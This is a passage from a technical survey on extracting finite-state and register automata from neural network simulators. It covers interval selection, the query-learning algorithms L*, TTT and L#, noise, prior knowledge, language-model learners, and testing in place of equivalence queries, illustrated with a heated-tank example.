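MELA's choice of intervals was tested against a version that used the same inputs and number of intervals but made all intervals equally wide. Across 15 configurations, MELA's machines had on average 54% fewer states and 45% fewer transitions, and they were 42% more accurate on unseen traces. The largest difference came from a set of denial-of-service attacks. Using the number of flows, MELA produced a machine with 3 states, and the equal-width version produced one with 290.

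The autopilot results suggest why poor intervals lead to large machines. When the learner used the throttle as its only numeric input, the equal-width version had only one input symbol. A deterministic machine with one input symbol can only count steps, and these machines had 178 and 180 states. MELA's machines for the throttle still had 126 and 133 states, so better intervals could not make up for an input that carried too little information.

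The accuracy figures deserve some caution. Seven of the nine machines for the intrusion detection system were 100% accurate, but the test traces averaged between 70 and 345 steps, while the learning traces averaged more than 1,400. The autopilot had only six test traces each for climbing and descending. Another limitation is that the decision tree uses only the current input. In the heated tank, the alarm also depends on earlier commands, so the current command alone would be a poor basis for placing the boundaries.

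### Ranges on the transitions

MELA uses one set of intervals for the whole machine, although different states may need different boundaries. A symbolic automaton labels each transition with a condition, such as a range of values, so each state can divide the inputs in its own way. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns such machines by queries, though their outputs still come from a finite set.

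The algorithm keeps a finite set of concrete input values and learns an ordinary Mealy machine over them. It then generalises each value to a range and makes an equivalence query about the result. Suppose the tank's input is a dial with whole-number settings, and the simulator heats at 50 or above and cools below that. If the learner has tried only 0, its hypothesis is that every setting cools. A counterexample with the setting 80 refutes this, and in the new hypothesis heating starts at 80. A counterexample with 60 moves the boundary to 60. Once a counterexample contains 50, the boundary is correct, and 0 and 50 are enough to represent all settings. Irie and colleagues call such values essential input characters.

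They prove that the algorithm terminates under certain assumptions and that the number of equivalence queries grows at most linearly with the number of states. The published bound for an earlier algorithm, Λ\*, was quadratic. In their experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer queries than the bound allows. However, the algorithm relies on counterexamples to correct its boundaries, and for a neural network these have to come from tests. If no test uses a setting between 50 and 59, the learned machine will wrongly cool at 55.

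*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) uses recorded traces to label transitions with ranges. The user first divides the input space into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The learner arranges the traces in a tree and labels each branch with the smallest interval that contains the values observed there, or the smallest box if there are several input variables. In the paper's example, traces with first inputs 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3 give a branch labelled from 1.4 to 3.39. If two traces pass through the same classes but end in different outputs, the division is too coarse and the user has to try a finer one. The learner then merges nodes that agree on acceptance and have similar hidden vectors, so it needs access to the network's hidden state.

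These labels show the range of values in the data. For example, if an automaton's only label for positive first inputs runs from 1.4 to 3.39, it has no transition for a first input of 0.5. But it treats all values within the interval alike, including those that appear in no trace.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks trained on seven small benchmark languages, in which numbers from 0 to 10 stand for one letter and numbers from −10 up to 0 for the other. The automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on 100% of the test sequences. In an earlier workshop version, they had reported agreement of about 63% to 99% on these languages, with automata of up to 43 states. They later found and corrected errors in their merging code and in the training of the networks. The benchmark is an easy case for the method, because only the range each number falls in matters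 and the right division is known in advance.

### Registers for comparing values

A finite set of intervals cannot capture every behaviour. Suppose a network accepts a sequence of temperatures only if each is higher than the one before. However finely an engineer divides the scale, some interval will contain two different values, such as 31.2 and 31.4. The network accepts the sequence 31.2, 31.4 and rejects 31.4, 31.2, but both become the same word.

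*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) defends its restriction to finite alphabets partly on the grounds that rounding real inputs usually loses little precision. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, 2025) object that rounding can hide comparisons between values at different positions. The two views are compatible, since a small rounding error in each value can still reverse or erase the order of two close values.

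Hong and colleagues instead learn register automata, which have finitely many states and a fixed number of registers that store input values. Each transition has a condition that compares the current input value with the registers or with constants, and the transition can store that value in a register. To recognise a rising sequence, the automaton needs one register for the previous value.

Their program searches for a small register automaton by making random changes to a candidate and usually keeping those that classify more of the labelled sequences correctly. It then draws fresh sequences from a reference distribution and compares the candidate with the network. The number of sequences is

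n = ⌈ln(1/ε) / (2γ²)⌉,

where ε is the permitted probability of error and γ is the slack in the estimate. With both set to 0.05, n is 600. The program tolerates at most 30 disagreements, which is 5% of the sample. If a candidate passes one such round, then with 95% confidence it agrees with the network on at least 90% of the distribution. The experiments allowed up to ten rounds, however, and the chances of a wrong acceptance can add up. Over ten rounds, the guaranteed confidence falls to 50%. Hong and colleagues point out that a larger sample fixes this, and here about 460 more sequences per round would be enough.

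The program also checks whether small changes to a sequence alter its classification. For each sequence that the automaton and the network classify the same way, it searches for a nearby sequence that the automaton classifies differently and runs that sequence through the network. If the network's classification changes too, the program has found a real instability in the network. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the learner uses it as new data.

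Hong and colleagues tested their program on 18 artificial languages and one task based on images of handwritten digits. For 17 of the languages, its search found automata that were at least 99.4% accurate and had at most six states and two registers. For the other language, which requires an even number of each of two letters, accuracy was only 79%. RALib, an existing active learner, took no more than 30 seconds to learn that language exactly, but it failed on three price patterns that Hong and colleagues' program learned with two registers.

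They then ran the full procedure 190 times, using two networks for each task and five ways of measuring the distance between sequences. It accepted an automaton in 38 runs, found a real instability in 142 and reached no conclusion in 10. The runs that reached a conclusion discarded 1,837 spurious counterexamples, so instabilities in the automaton were often absent from the network. The network may also be unstable near a sequence where the accepted automaton is stable. The guarantee of agreement covers only the reference distribution, so it is weak evidence about sequences that this distribution rarely produces.

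Registers would not help with the tank that cools by 7 degrees. They can copy and compare values but can't add or subtract, so the automaton would still have to keep track of 21 separate temperatures.

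## Learning a Mealy machine by queries

Once a mapper has reduced a neural simulator's signals to symbols, a program can work out the state machine by running input sequences it chooses. The classic algorithm for this is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for DFAs. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes a version for Mealy machines, which works as follows.

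### The observation table

L\* keeps its observations in a table. Each row is labeled with a prefix, an input sequence that takes the system from a reset to some state. Each column is labeled with a suffix, a further input sequence that tests how the system behaves from that state. The cell contains the outputs the system produces during the suffix. L\* treats two prefixes as leading to the same state as long as their rows match. This check covers only the suffixes that have a column, rather than all continuations as the Myhill–Nerode definition requires.

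Some rows stand for states and others for transitions. The prefix of a state row is an access sequence, the input sequence the learner uses to reach that state. The prefix of a transition row extends an access sequence by one input symbol, so the learner can find out where that transition leads.

1. Start with the empty sequence ε as the only access sequence and one column for each input symbol.
2. Fill every empty cell with an output query that runs the prefix and then the suffix.
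3. Check whether the table is closed, meaning that every transition row matches some state row. A transition row that matches none has reached a new state. Turn it into a state row, add transition rows for its successors and go back to step 2.
4. Build the hypothesis, with one state for each state row and ε as the start. From the state with access sequence s, the input i leads to the state whose row matches the row for s followed by i. The output is the entry in row s and column i.
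5. Ask an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, use it to add columns and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

### A run on the heated tank

The original heated tank has three states (20, 30 and 40 degrees), the inputs h and c, and an alarm that sounds only when it is heated at 40 degrees. L\* begins with this table. The learner has no access to the temperatures in the last column.

| Row | Prefix | h | c | Temperature |
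|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | ε | ok | ok | 20 |
| Transition | h | ok | ok | 30 |
| Transition | c | ok | ok | 20 |

All the rows match, so the table is closed and the hypothesis has a single state that outputs "ok" for every input. A model checker would prove that this hypothesis never sounds the alarm.

The equivalence query returns the counterexample hhh, to which the tank responds "ok ok alarm". A simple way to use it is to add all its suffixes as columns. The table already has h, so L\* adds hh and hhh. In column hh, the row for ε contains "ok ok" and the row for h contains "ok alarm". The table is no longer closed, so h becomes a state row and L\* adds transition rows for hh and hc. The row for hh also matches no state row, so it becomes the third state row and L\* adds transition rows for hhh and hhc. Every transition row now matches a state row.

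| Row | Prefix | h | c | hh | hhh | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | ε | ok | ok | ok ok | ok ok alarm | 20 |
| State | h | ok | ok | ok alarm | ok alarm alarm | 30 |
| State | hh | alarm | ok | alarm alarm | alarm alarm alarm | 40 |
| Transition | c | ok | ok | ok ok | ok ok alarm | 20 |
| Transition | hc | ok | ok | ok ok | ok ok alarm | 20 |
| Transition | hhh | alarm | ok | alarm alarm | alarm alarm alarm | 40 |
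| Transition | hhc | ok | ok | ok alarm | ok alarm alarm | 30 |

Matching rows determine the transitions. For example, the row for hhc matches the row for h, so cooling in the third state leads to the second. The resulting machine is the same as the tank's, so the next equivalence query finds no difference.

Angluin's original version instead adds the counterexample's prefixes h, hh and hhh as state rows. Two state rows may then match, so the table must be consistent as well as closed. A table is consistent if, whenever two state rows match, appending the same input symbol to both prefixes gives rows that also match. With only the columns h and c, the rows for ε and h match, but appending h to each prefix gives h and hh, whose rows differ in column h. L\* repairs this by putting the appended symbol in front of the suffix where the rows differ, which gives the new column hh. When counterexamples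 add only columns, as in the run above, no two state rows ever match, so the table is always consistent.

### What correct answers guarantee

If every answer is correct and the system has finitely many states, L\* stops with the smallest Mealy machine that matches the system on every input sequence. If this machine has n states, there can never be more than n state rows, because any two state rows differ in some column and so their prefixes lead to different states. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state row, so after at most n − 1 counterexamples the table has a row for every state and no further counterexample can exist.

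It also follows that an unfinished hypothesis never has too many states. Instead, it merges situations in which the system behaves differently, as the one-state hypothesis for the tank did.

With an efficient way of analysing counterexamples, L\* needs

O(kn² + n log m)

output queries in the worst case, where k is the number of input symbols, n is the number of states in the smallest machine and m is the length of the longest counterexample. The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. The first term roughly counts the cells of the table, which has at most kn + 1 rows and gains at most n − 1 columns from counterexamples. The second term covers the analysis of the counterexamples. A learner that starts with a column for every input symbol also fills about k²n further cells, which matters if the alphabet is larger than the machine.

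The value of kn² is 18 for the three-state tank and only 882 for the 21-state version that cools by 7 degrees.

The bound doesn't count the work of answering equivalence queries, and a learner can't do without them. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* proves that membership queries alone cannot identify a DFA exactly in polynomial time, even if each answer also lists the next symbols that could still lead to an accepted word. For example, if a simulator works like a combination lock and sounds an alarm only after one particular sequence of 20 inputs from {h, c}, a learner without other help may have to try about a million sequences to find it.

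### Long counterexamples

Counterexamples for a neural simulator may come from long simulated runs, and most of their symbols are irrelevant. Angluin's version can add a row for every prefix, so a counterexample with 1,000 symbols may add 1,000 rows. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to extract one useful suffix from a counterexample of that length with about ten queries.

Their method replaces the first i symbols of the counterexample, which has length m, with the access sequence of the state the hypothesis reaches after them. It then runs the remaining symbols and checks whether the system still disagrees with the hypothesis. The two disagree at i = 0, because nothing has changed, and agree at i = m, because no symbols remain. Somewhere in between, replacing one more symbol removes the disagreement, and a binary search finds such a symbol in about log₂ m queries. The symbols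 after it form a suffix that separates two prefixes the hypothesis had merged.

In the tank's counterexample hhh, the one-state hypothesis is still in its start state after the first h, so the method replaces that h with ε. The remaining inputs hh then produce "ok ok", as the hypothesis predicts. The suffix hh therefore separates h from ε. The column hh alone distinguishes all three states, so the column hhh in the table above was unnecessary.

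In 2014, Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen introduced TTT, an algorithm that replaces the table. *Tutorial: Automata Learning in Practice* (Howar, Isberner and Steffen, 2014) describes it as three trees that avoid redundancy. One tree stores the access sequences and another the suffixes. The third, the discrimination tree, has a suffix at each inner node, an output on each branch and a state at each leaf. To find where a transition leads, the learner runs the transition's prefix followed by the suffix at the root, takes the branch with the observed output and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf. With a table, it would run every suffix. For the tank, one node with the suffix hh is enough, and each transition needs one query. TTT also replaces long suffixes with shorter ones as it learns more about the machine.

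In *LearnLib*, a paper about their open-source Java library of learning algorithms, Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) choose TTT for systems under continuous monitoring, where a discrepancy may appear only after days of operation. A discrepancy may also appear only late in a long recording of a policy acting in a simulator.

### L# and apartness

L\* and TTT group prefixes that look equivalent and split the groups when new evidence arrives. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that instead looks for proof that two states differ. Two states are apart if the learner has run the same input sequence from both and seen different outputs. That sequence is called a witness. Once two states are apart, no later observation can change that.

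L# stores all its runs in an observation tree, whose root is the reset state and whose branches are inputs with their outputs. Part of the tree is the basis, a set of nodes that are all apart from each other and so must be different states. The frontier consists of the nodes one step beyond the basis. L# applies four rules in any order:

- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, move it into the basis.
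- If a basis node lacks a transition for some input, run that input.
- If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, run their witness from the frontier node. The result must rule out at least one of them.
- If the basis has all its transitions and no frontier node is apart from the whole basis, build a hypothesis. Check it against the tree, and if it agrees, ask an equivalence query.

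On the tank, L# first runs h and c and proposes the same one-state machine as L\*. The counterexample hhh then adds a branch with the outputs "ok ok alarm". Input h produces "ok" from the nodes reached by ε and h but "alarm" from the node reached by hh, which sets the third node apart from the other two. The sequence hh sets the first two apart. All three states therefore enter the basis without new queries. L# still has to run the missing inputs hc and hhc, and then the witness hh from the four frontier nodes.

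These runs are chh, hchh, hhchh and hhhhh, and together they contain every output the learner needed. A learner that uses an observation table needs eight such runs. It also tries c after every transition, although the output for c is "ok" in every state.

L# has the same worst-case query bound as L\* with Rivest and Schapire's method and as TTT. Vaandrager and colleagues also bound the number of input symbols by O(kmn² + nm log m), provided the length of counterexamples is at least roughly the number of states. For a neural simulator, the number of symbols reflects the amount of computation better than the number of queries does, because every symbol needs at least one pass through the network.

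They compared the algorithms on models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, repeating each experiment 100 times. The basic version of L# did no better than TTT during learning. An improved version chooses each input based on the outputs so far, so a single run can often distinguish several states. This version was among the fastest on every model, while L\* with Rivest and Schapire's method was the slowest. When the count included the tests used in place of equivalence queries, the differences nearly disappeared, because testing took most of the effort.

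For a small machine and a fast network, the choice of algorithm matters little, and a table is the easiest to inspect. TTT suits long counterexamples. L# suits cases where each run takes a lot of time or compute, or where the engineer already has recordings that start from a reset, since these can go straight into the tree. But the tree can become very large. The L# prototype could not learn an industrial controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, and Vaandrager and colleagues estimated that the tree would need about 25 million nodes.

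### Running the queries on a network

A learning library needs only two functions from the system, one that resets it and one that takes an input symbol and returns an output symbol. The reset has to cover everything that carries information from one step to the next. In a recurrent simulator this is the hidden vector, and in a feed-forward simulator it is the last prediction and any stored history. In a closed loop, the policy's memory and any stateful mapper must also be reset. If the reset misses anything, the outputs depend on the previous query and the table records false differences.

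Speed is the main advantage of a network over a physical device. Muškardin reports that learning a three-state model of the MQTT message protocol took about 260 seconds, while the Python library AALpy can learn a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about one second. Almost all of that difference is the system's response time. A neural simulator's speed falls between the two, depending on its size, and three measures make it faster.

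The first is batching. The empty cells of a table don't depend on each other, so the network can process all their input sequences together. The improved version of L# benefits less, because each input depends on the outputs before it. A few hundred fixed queries in one batch may therefore finish sooner than a few dozen adaptive ones.

A cache avoids repeated runs. The output of a run includes the outputs of all its prefixes, so the eight runs mentioned above fill all 28 cells of the tank's second table. Frohme and colleagues combine such a cache with a component that distributes batches over several copies of the system.

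With a network, unlike with most devices, the learner can also save the hidden vector at the end of each access sequence and run suffixes from there, without repeating the access sequence. This saves a lot of computation if the access sequences are long and the suffixes are short.

### Random outputs and numerical noise

L\* assumes that the same word always produces the same outputs. Suppose the tank simulator samples its outputs at random and misses the alarm one time in ten, but the temperature is unaffected. In the second table above, a row for 40 degrees contains six outputs that should be "alarm". If each cell comes from a separate run, all six are correct only 53% of the time. Otherwise the row may match no state row, and L\* adds a state that the tank doesn't have. The false state needs its own transition rows, which can also contain missed alarms, so the table may keep growing.

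L# has the same weakness, since one wrong output can set two nodes apart for good.

Restoring the same random seed at every reset makes the outputs repeatable but does not simplify the system. The network then uses the same stream of random numbers in every run. If the fourth number suppresses the alarm, the output depends on the number of steps as well as the temperature, and the learned machine needs extra states to count steps. Batching can also change which random numbers each run receives. Fixed seeds are useful for reproducing an experiment, but a learner of deterministic machines works better with a deterministic output, such as the mean or the most likely value.

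Another option is to repeat each query and take the most common output. With five repetitions, the error rate for each output falls from 10% to below 1%. But if the missed alarms are part of the simulator's real behaviour, the majority vote removes them, and the learned machine's alarm never fails. An analyst who cares about such failures needs a stochastic model, such as the MDPs that Tappler and colleagues learn by repeated queries.

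Numerical noise can affect even a deterministic network. Computers round after each addition, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the terms, which can change with the batch size or the hardware. This matters only near a threshold. If the alarm signal is 0.5000001 when a query runs alone and 0.4999999 when it runs in a batch, the mapper returns "alarm" in one case and "ok" in the other. Repeating the query under the same conditions gives the same answer, so a majority vote doesn't help, and a cache keeps whichever answer came first. An engineer can reduce the problem by placing thresholds where the network's outputs rarely fall, keeping the batch size fixed and logging every value that lies very close to a threshold.

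Researchers have begun to study such persistent errors, mostly to use language models to answer membership queries. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, define a teacher whose answers contain random but persistent errors. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* replaces the exact comparison of prefixes with a statistical test. The method estimates the error rate and treats two prefixes as the same state if their answers disagree no more often than errors alone would cause. It provably converges if the equivalence queries are exact. Without exact queries, such a test could treat a real but rare difference as noise. For example, very few suffixes distinguish 22 from 23 degrees in the tank that cools by 7 degrees.

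### Using what the engineer already knows

Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager prove in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* that any learner needs a minimum combined number of output and equivalence queries. To reduce the number of queries further, some recent methods therefore give the learner additional knowledge about the system.

In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) consider systems in which every output after an error is also an error. The truck mapper described earlier, which repeats "crash" until the next reset, creates such a system. Their version of L# stops each query at the first error.

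The engineer can also supply a reference, a DFA that rejects words known to cause errors. The learner doesn't run the rejected words. For a policy, the reference could exclude physically impossible observation sequences, such as one in which a car jumps from one place to another.

A reference can greatly reduce the number of input symbols the learner needs. One test system, a component of a machine for making computer chips, had 115 states. With a reference that listed exactly the words that cause errors, the learner needed 8,368 symbols on average, including tests and resets. Without a reference, the error-aware learner had found only 73 states when it reached the limit of a million symbols, and ordinary L# had found 27. Such a precise reference is rarely available in practice, and Kruger and colleagues took theirs from the known model of the component. For implementations of the internet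 security protocol TLS, they also wrote more cautious references by hand from the protocol's specification, and these still reduced the number of symbols needed.

A learner that trusts every rejection by its reference can produce a wrong machine if the reference is wrong. When Kruger and colleagues redirected four transitions in each correct TLS reference, such a learner produced a wrong machine in 55.6% of the runs. With references learned from random traces, it did so in 87.1%. For a neural simulator, trusting the reference means assuming that the network produces an error on every word that the reference rejects, which an analyst may want to test. A slower variant avoids this risk by using the reference only to decide which queries to try first.

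*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) lets the engineer supply rewrite rules. A rule l → r means that replacing l with r anywhere in a word never changes whether the system accepts it. Suppose a version of the tank accepts a word if the alarm has not sounded. Two cooling steps always bring the tank to 20 degrees, so ccc → cc is a correct rule. A filter between the learner and the system shortens each word as far as the rules allow and reuses the system's answer if it already has one for the shortened word.

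The filter also checks each hypothesis before an equivalence query. In every state, l and r must lead to the same next state. If they don't, a single membership query yields a counterexample. This works with L\*, TTT and L#, and Fica and Otop report substantial savings.

They also warn that wrong advice can stop the learner from ever finding the right machine. In the tank example, an engineer might write the rule hc → ε, reasoning that heating and cooling cancel out. The rule holds at 20 and 30 degrees, but at 40 the heating step sets off the alarm. The filter would shorten hhhc to hh and report that no alarm had sounded. It would also reject the correct machine for breaking the rule.

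When an automaton's behavior on some words doesn't matter, an engineer can use a separating automaton. It must accept one set of words and reject another, but may accept or reject the rest, which can make it smaller. *Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) adapts the observation tree and apartness of L# to find the smallest such automaton.

### Language models as learners

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can choose the queries and build the automaton themselves. They let six models make membership queries and exact equivalence queries on 80 randomly generated DFAs, each with two input symbols and two to nine states. Each model could use up to twice as many queries as the better of L\* and TTT needed.

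L\* and TTT identified every automaton. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 85% of those with four or five states, but no language model exceeded 25% on those with eight or nine. Three models that ran without step-by-step reasoning never succeeded on automata with four or more states. Even in its successful runs on the largest automata, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. The 480 runs cost roughly $1,200, with individual runs taking up to about 20 hours and costing up to about $50.

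To find out why the models failed, Menaged and colleagues ran passive learning algorithms on the answers each model had collected. In some cases a passive algorithm could find the right automaton, so the model had enough information but inferred the wrong automaton from it. In others the model chose the wrong queries, which was the main problem for the weaker models. The models also wasted more queries as the runs grew longer, by repeating earlier ones or proposing automata that contradicted known answers. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model made these mistakes about 20% of the time.

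Menaged and colleagues published these results in June 2026, and newer models may do better. The models they tested also could not run code during the test. An agent that can run code could call L\* from a library.

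## Replacing the equivalence query with tests

L\*, TTT and L# all stop when an equivalence query finds no difference between the hypothesis and the system. With a black-box network, nobody can answer that query exactly. If the longest test so far had 1,000 inputs, a system that matches the hypothesis for 1,000 inputs and then behaves differently would have passed every test. Kruger and colleagues point out that such a system exists for any finite set of tests, so passing them never proves that a hypothesis is right.

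Access to the weights isn't enough to answer the equivalence query either. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026) note in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that the equivalence of a recurrent network and a DFA is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer the query in every case. This result applies to networks whose hidden vectors can take infinitely many values. On a real computer, the hidden vectors can take only finitely many values, but still far too many to enumerate.

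Practical learners therefore run tests instead. Each test is an ordinary output query, and the learner compares the result with the hypothesis's prediction. If they differ, the learner has a genuine counterexample, because the network itself produced the output. If every test passes, the hypothesis may still be wrong. A learner that stops too early produces a machine that lacks some of the system's behaviour, possibly the behaviour the analyst is looking for. Testing also accounts for most of a learner's interactions with the system, according to Kruger and colleagues.

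### Random sampling

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, replaces each equivalence query with randomly drawn tests. Let D be the test distribution, a probability distribution over input words. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that a word drawn from D exposes a difference from the system. The analyst chooses the largest acceptable error, ε, and the acceptable risk, δ, of ending up with a hypothesis whose error is larger than that. To test its i-th hypothesis, the learner draws

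qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

words from D. If the hypothesis and the system agree on all of them, the learner stops.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the i-th hypothesis has an error above ε. One random word misses the difference with probability below 1 − ε, so qᵢ independent words all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^qᵢ. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this probability is below

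e^(−εqᵢ) ≤ e^(−ln(1/δ) − i ln 2) = δ/2ⁱ.

Each time the learner tests a new hypothesis, it could accept a bad one. These risks add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the final hypothesis has an error of at most ε. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

The term i ln 2 increases the number of tests each round to account for repeated attempts. The register-automaton method of Hong and colleagues has no such term, so its guaranteed confidence falls with every round.

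With ε and δ both at 0.0005, the first hypothesis needs about 16,600 tests and the tenth about 29,100. Raising confidence by making δ a thousand times smaller adds only about 13,800 tests per hypothesis, whereas raising accuracy by making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests. Each hypothesis must be tested on new words, because the learner has already fitted it to the old ones.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) used this method to look for security flaws in Sancus, a processor architecture that isolates a program's secrets in protected memory. They set both parameters to 0.01, which requires 530 tests for the first hypothesis. Their software builds each test by repeatedly picking a random action from those allowed by a description of the attacker and the protected program. By comparing the learned models, they found previously undocumented attacks.

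Those attacks are real regardless of the test distribution, because anyone can replay them on the system. The distribution matters when the search finds nothing, because the guarantee then covers only randomly assembled sequences of actions, while a real attacker chooses them deliberately.

An example from Angluin shows how far approximate learning can be from exact learning. Suppose a system accepts exactly one string of n bits. In the worst case, a learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify it exactly, but the number of random examples a PAC learner needs grows only linearly with n. If none of the examples is the accepted string, the PAC learner can name any string it hasn't seen. The answer is probably wrong, but random tests will rarely reveal this.

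### A tank with 21 levels

The same thing can happen with a simulator. In a version of the heated tank where h adds one degree and c removes one, there are 21 levels from 20 to 40 degrees. As before, heating at 40 sounds the alarm, and L\* first proposes a one-state machine that never sounds it.

The shortest word that refutes this hypothesis consists of 21 heating steps. There are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 words of that length, and all the others contain at least one cooling step, which leaves too few heating steps to set off the alarm. If the tests are uniformly random words of length 21, the probability that 16,600 of them all miss the alarm is

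(1 − 1/2,097,152)^16,600 ≈ 99.2%.

The learner will almost certainly accept the hypothesis, and a model checker will then prove that the alarm never sounds.

The PAC statement remains true because the hypothesis is wrong on only one word in 2,097,152, about a thousandth of the permitted error. To rule out this hypothesis, the analyst would have to set ε below 1/2,097,152. The formula would then require about 17 million tests, over eight times the number of words of that length. Yet a single counterexample would be enough to learn the whole machine, because a suffix of 20 heating steps distinguishes all 21 levels.

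This example also shows a problem in Busi and colleagues' proof. They bound the probability that their final security check is wrong, but they treat ε as the probability that a learned model differs from its system at all, when ε only limits how often the two differ on random words. The one-state model of the tank has an error rate well below ε and still gives the wrong answer about the alarm.

Longer tests would help with this tank. The temperature drifts up and down during a random word of 100 symbols, and the alarm sounds in about 6% of such words. Fifty of them would refute the hypothesis with a probability of about 96%. But if c cooled the tank to 20 degrees in one step, the alarm would require 21 uninterrupted heating steps. Only about one in 52,000 random words of that length contains such a run, so 16,600 tests would miss the alarm with a probability of about 73%.

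### Conformance testing

Conformance testing uses the structure of the hypothesis to choose the tests. The classic technique is the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed in the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it in terms of two sets of words. The state cover C contains an access sequence for every state of the hypothesis. The characterisation set W contains enough suffixes to distinguish any two of its states. For an input alphabet Σ and a chosen number k, the test suite is

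T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W.

Each test brings the system to a known state, applies up to k + 1 arbitrary symbols, and ends with a suffix that helps identify the state reached. The suite is k-complete, meaning that any system that differs from the hypothesis and has at most k more states than the hypothesis fails at least one test.

For the three-state tank, C can be {ε, h, hh} and W can be {hh}. With k = 0, the suite reduces to four tests, chh, hchh, hhchh and hhhhh, because all the others are prefixes of these. L# already ran these four to complete its machine, so repeating them would add nothing. With k = 1 there are eight tests. Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by the size of the alphabet, which is two here, so there are 4,096 tests for k = 10 and about 4.2 million for k = 20. With an alphabet of 125 symbols, each extra state makes the suite about 125 times larger.

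The 21-level tank has 20 more states than the one-state hypothesis. That hypothesis needs only the empty word in C and in W, so the suite for k = 20 consists of all words of up to 21 symbols. Removing words that are prefixes of others still leaves all 2,097,152 words of length 21. With k = 19, no test is long enough to trigger the alarm, so the wrong hypothesis passes.

The number k can also stand for a distance. Kocsis and colleagues prove that the suite is complete for all systems in which every state can be reached by a word from C followed by at most k symbols. Kruger and colleagues mention a closely related guarantee, k-A-completeness, where A is the set of access sequences. With a one-state hypothesis, two input symbols and k = 10, a suite of 2,048 words covers such systems with up to 2,047 states, compared with 11 states under the usual reading of k-completeness. But all those states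 must be within ten inputs of the start, and the tank's top level is 20 inputs away.

For a network, neither reading gives the engineer a usable value of k. Counting the possible hidden vectors gives a bound that is far too large, and counting dimensions doesn't give a smaller one, because a single real number can store 21 levels or 21,000. The size of the training task is no guide either. Weiss and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 50 hidden units per layer on random languages whose smallest DFAs had ten states. Many of these networks learned their language imperfectly, and the extracted automata averaged 68 states for one type of network and 76 for another. In practice, the engineer chooses k according to the available time, so the guarantee depends on an unchecked assumption.

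Knowing about errors can make the test suites smaller. For systems whose errors are permanent, Kruger and colleagues cut each test after the first error that the hypothesis predicts, and prove that the shortened suite is still complete. With a correct reference, which rejects words that cause errors, they can cut tests before the error occurs. In a toy model of the TLS protocol, a reference that rejected exactly the words that cause errors reduced a suite of seven tests to one test of two symbols.

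Kocsis and colleagues also extend the W-method to what they call effectful automata. These include non-deterministic automata, in which a word can lead to several states at once, and weighted automata, which assign each word a number. An engineer could already convert a non-deterministic automaton into a DFA whose states are sets of the original states, but n states can produce up to 2ⁿ sets. The new method doesn't need an access sequence for every set, as long as the sets it reaches can be combined to form the others. In the two cases Kocsis and colleagues work out, non-deterministic automata and automata with integer weights, each word has one fixed answer, so their test suites don't cover a simulator whose outputs vary from run to run.

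### Comparing the hypothesis with a partition of the hidden space

Random sampling and the W-method use only the network's outputs. Weiss and colleagues also use its hidden vectors to decide which words to test. They divide the space of hidden vectors into cells and treat each cell as a state of a second automaton, called the abstraction. To find a cell's transitions, they take the first hidden vector that reached the cell and compute where the network sends it on each input symbol. At the start, one cell covers the whole space.

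The method then compares the abstraction with the DFA that L\* has proposed:

1. Explore the abstraction from the network's initial vector, and follow the same words through the hypothesis.
2. If the network and the hypothesis classify a word differently, return it to L\* as a counterexample.
3. If two words reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis, find a suffix that distinguishes those two states. Run both words through the network with this suffix added.
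4. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either extended word, return that word as a counterexample. Otherwise the network also distinguishes the two original words, so the cell is too coarse. Split it and return to step 1.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues split a cell with a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The first split is deliberately finer, but each later split adds only one cell, so the abstraction stays small even if the hidden vectors are long. Every counterexample comes from a run of the network, so each state of the learned automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour.

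Accepting a hypothesis shows only that two approximations agree. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the network matches either one. On the 21-level tank, the method would begin with one cell and a one-state hypothesis. Heating from the start leads to 21 degrees, and cooling leaves the tank at 20. Neither action sounds the alarm, and both resulting vectors fall into the only cell, so the exploration ends and the method accepts the hypothesis. More time would not help, because splitting a cell requires two different states in the hypothesis.

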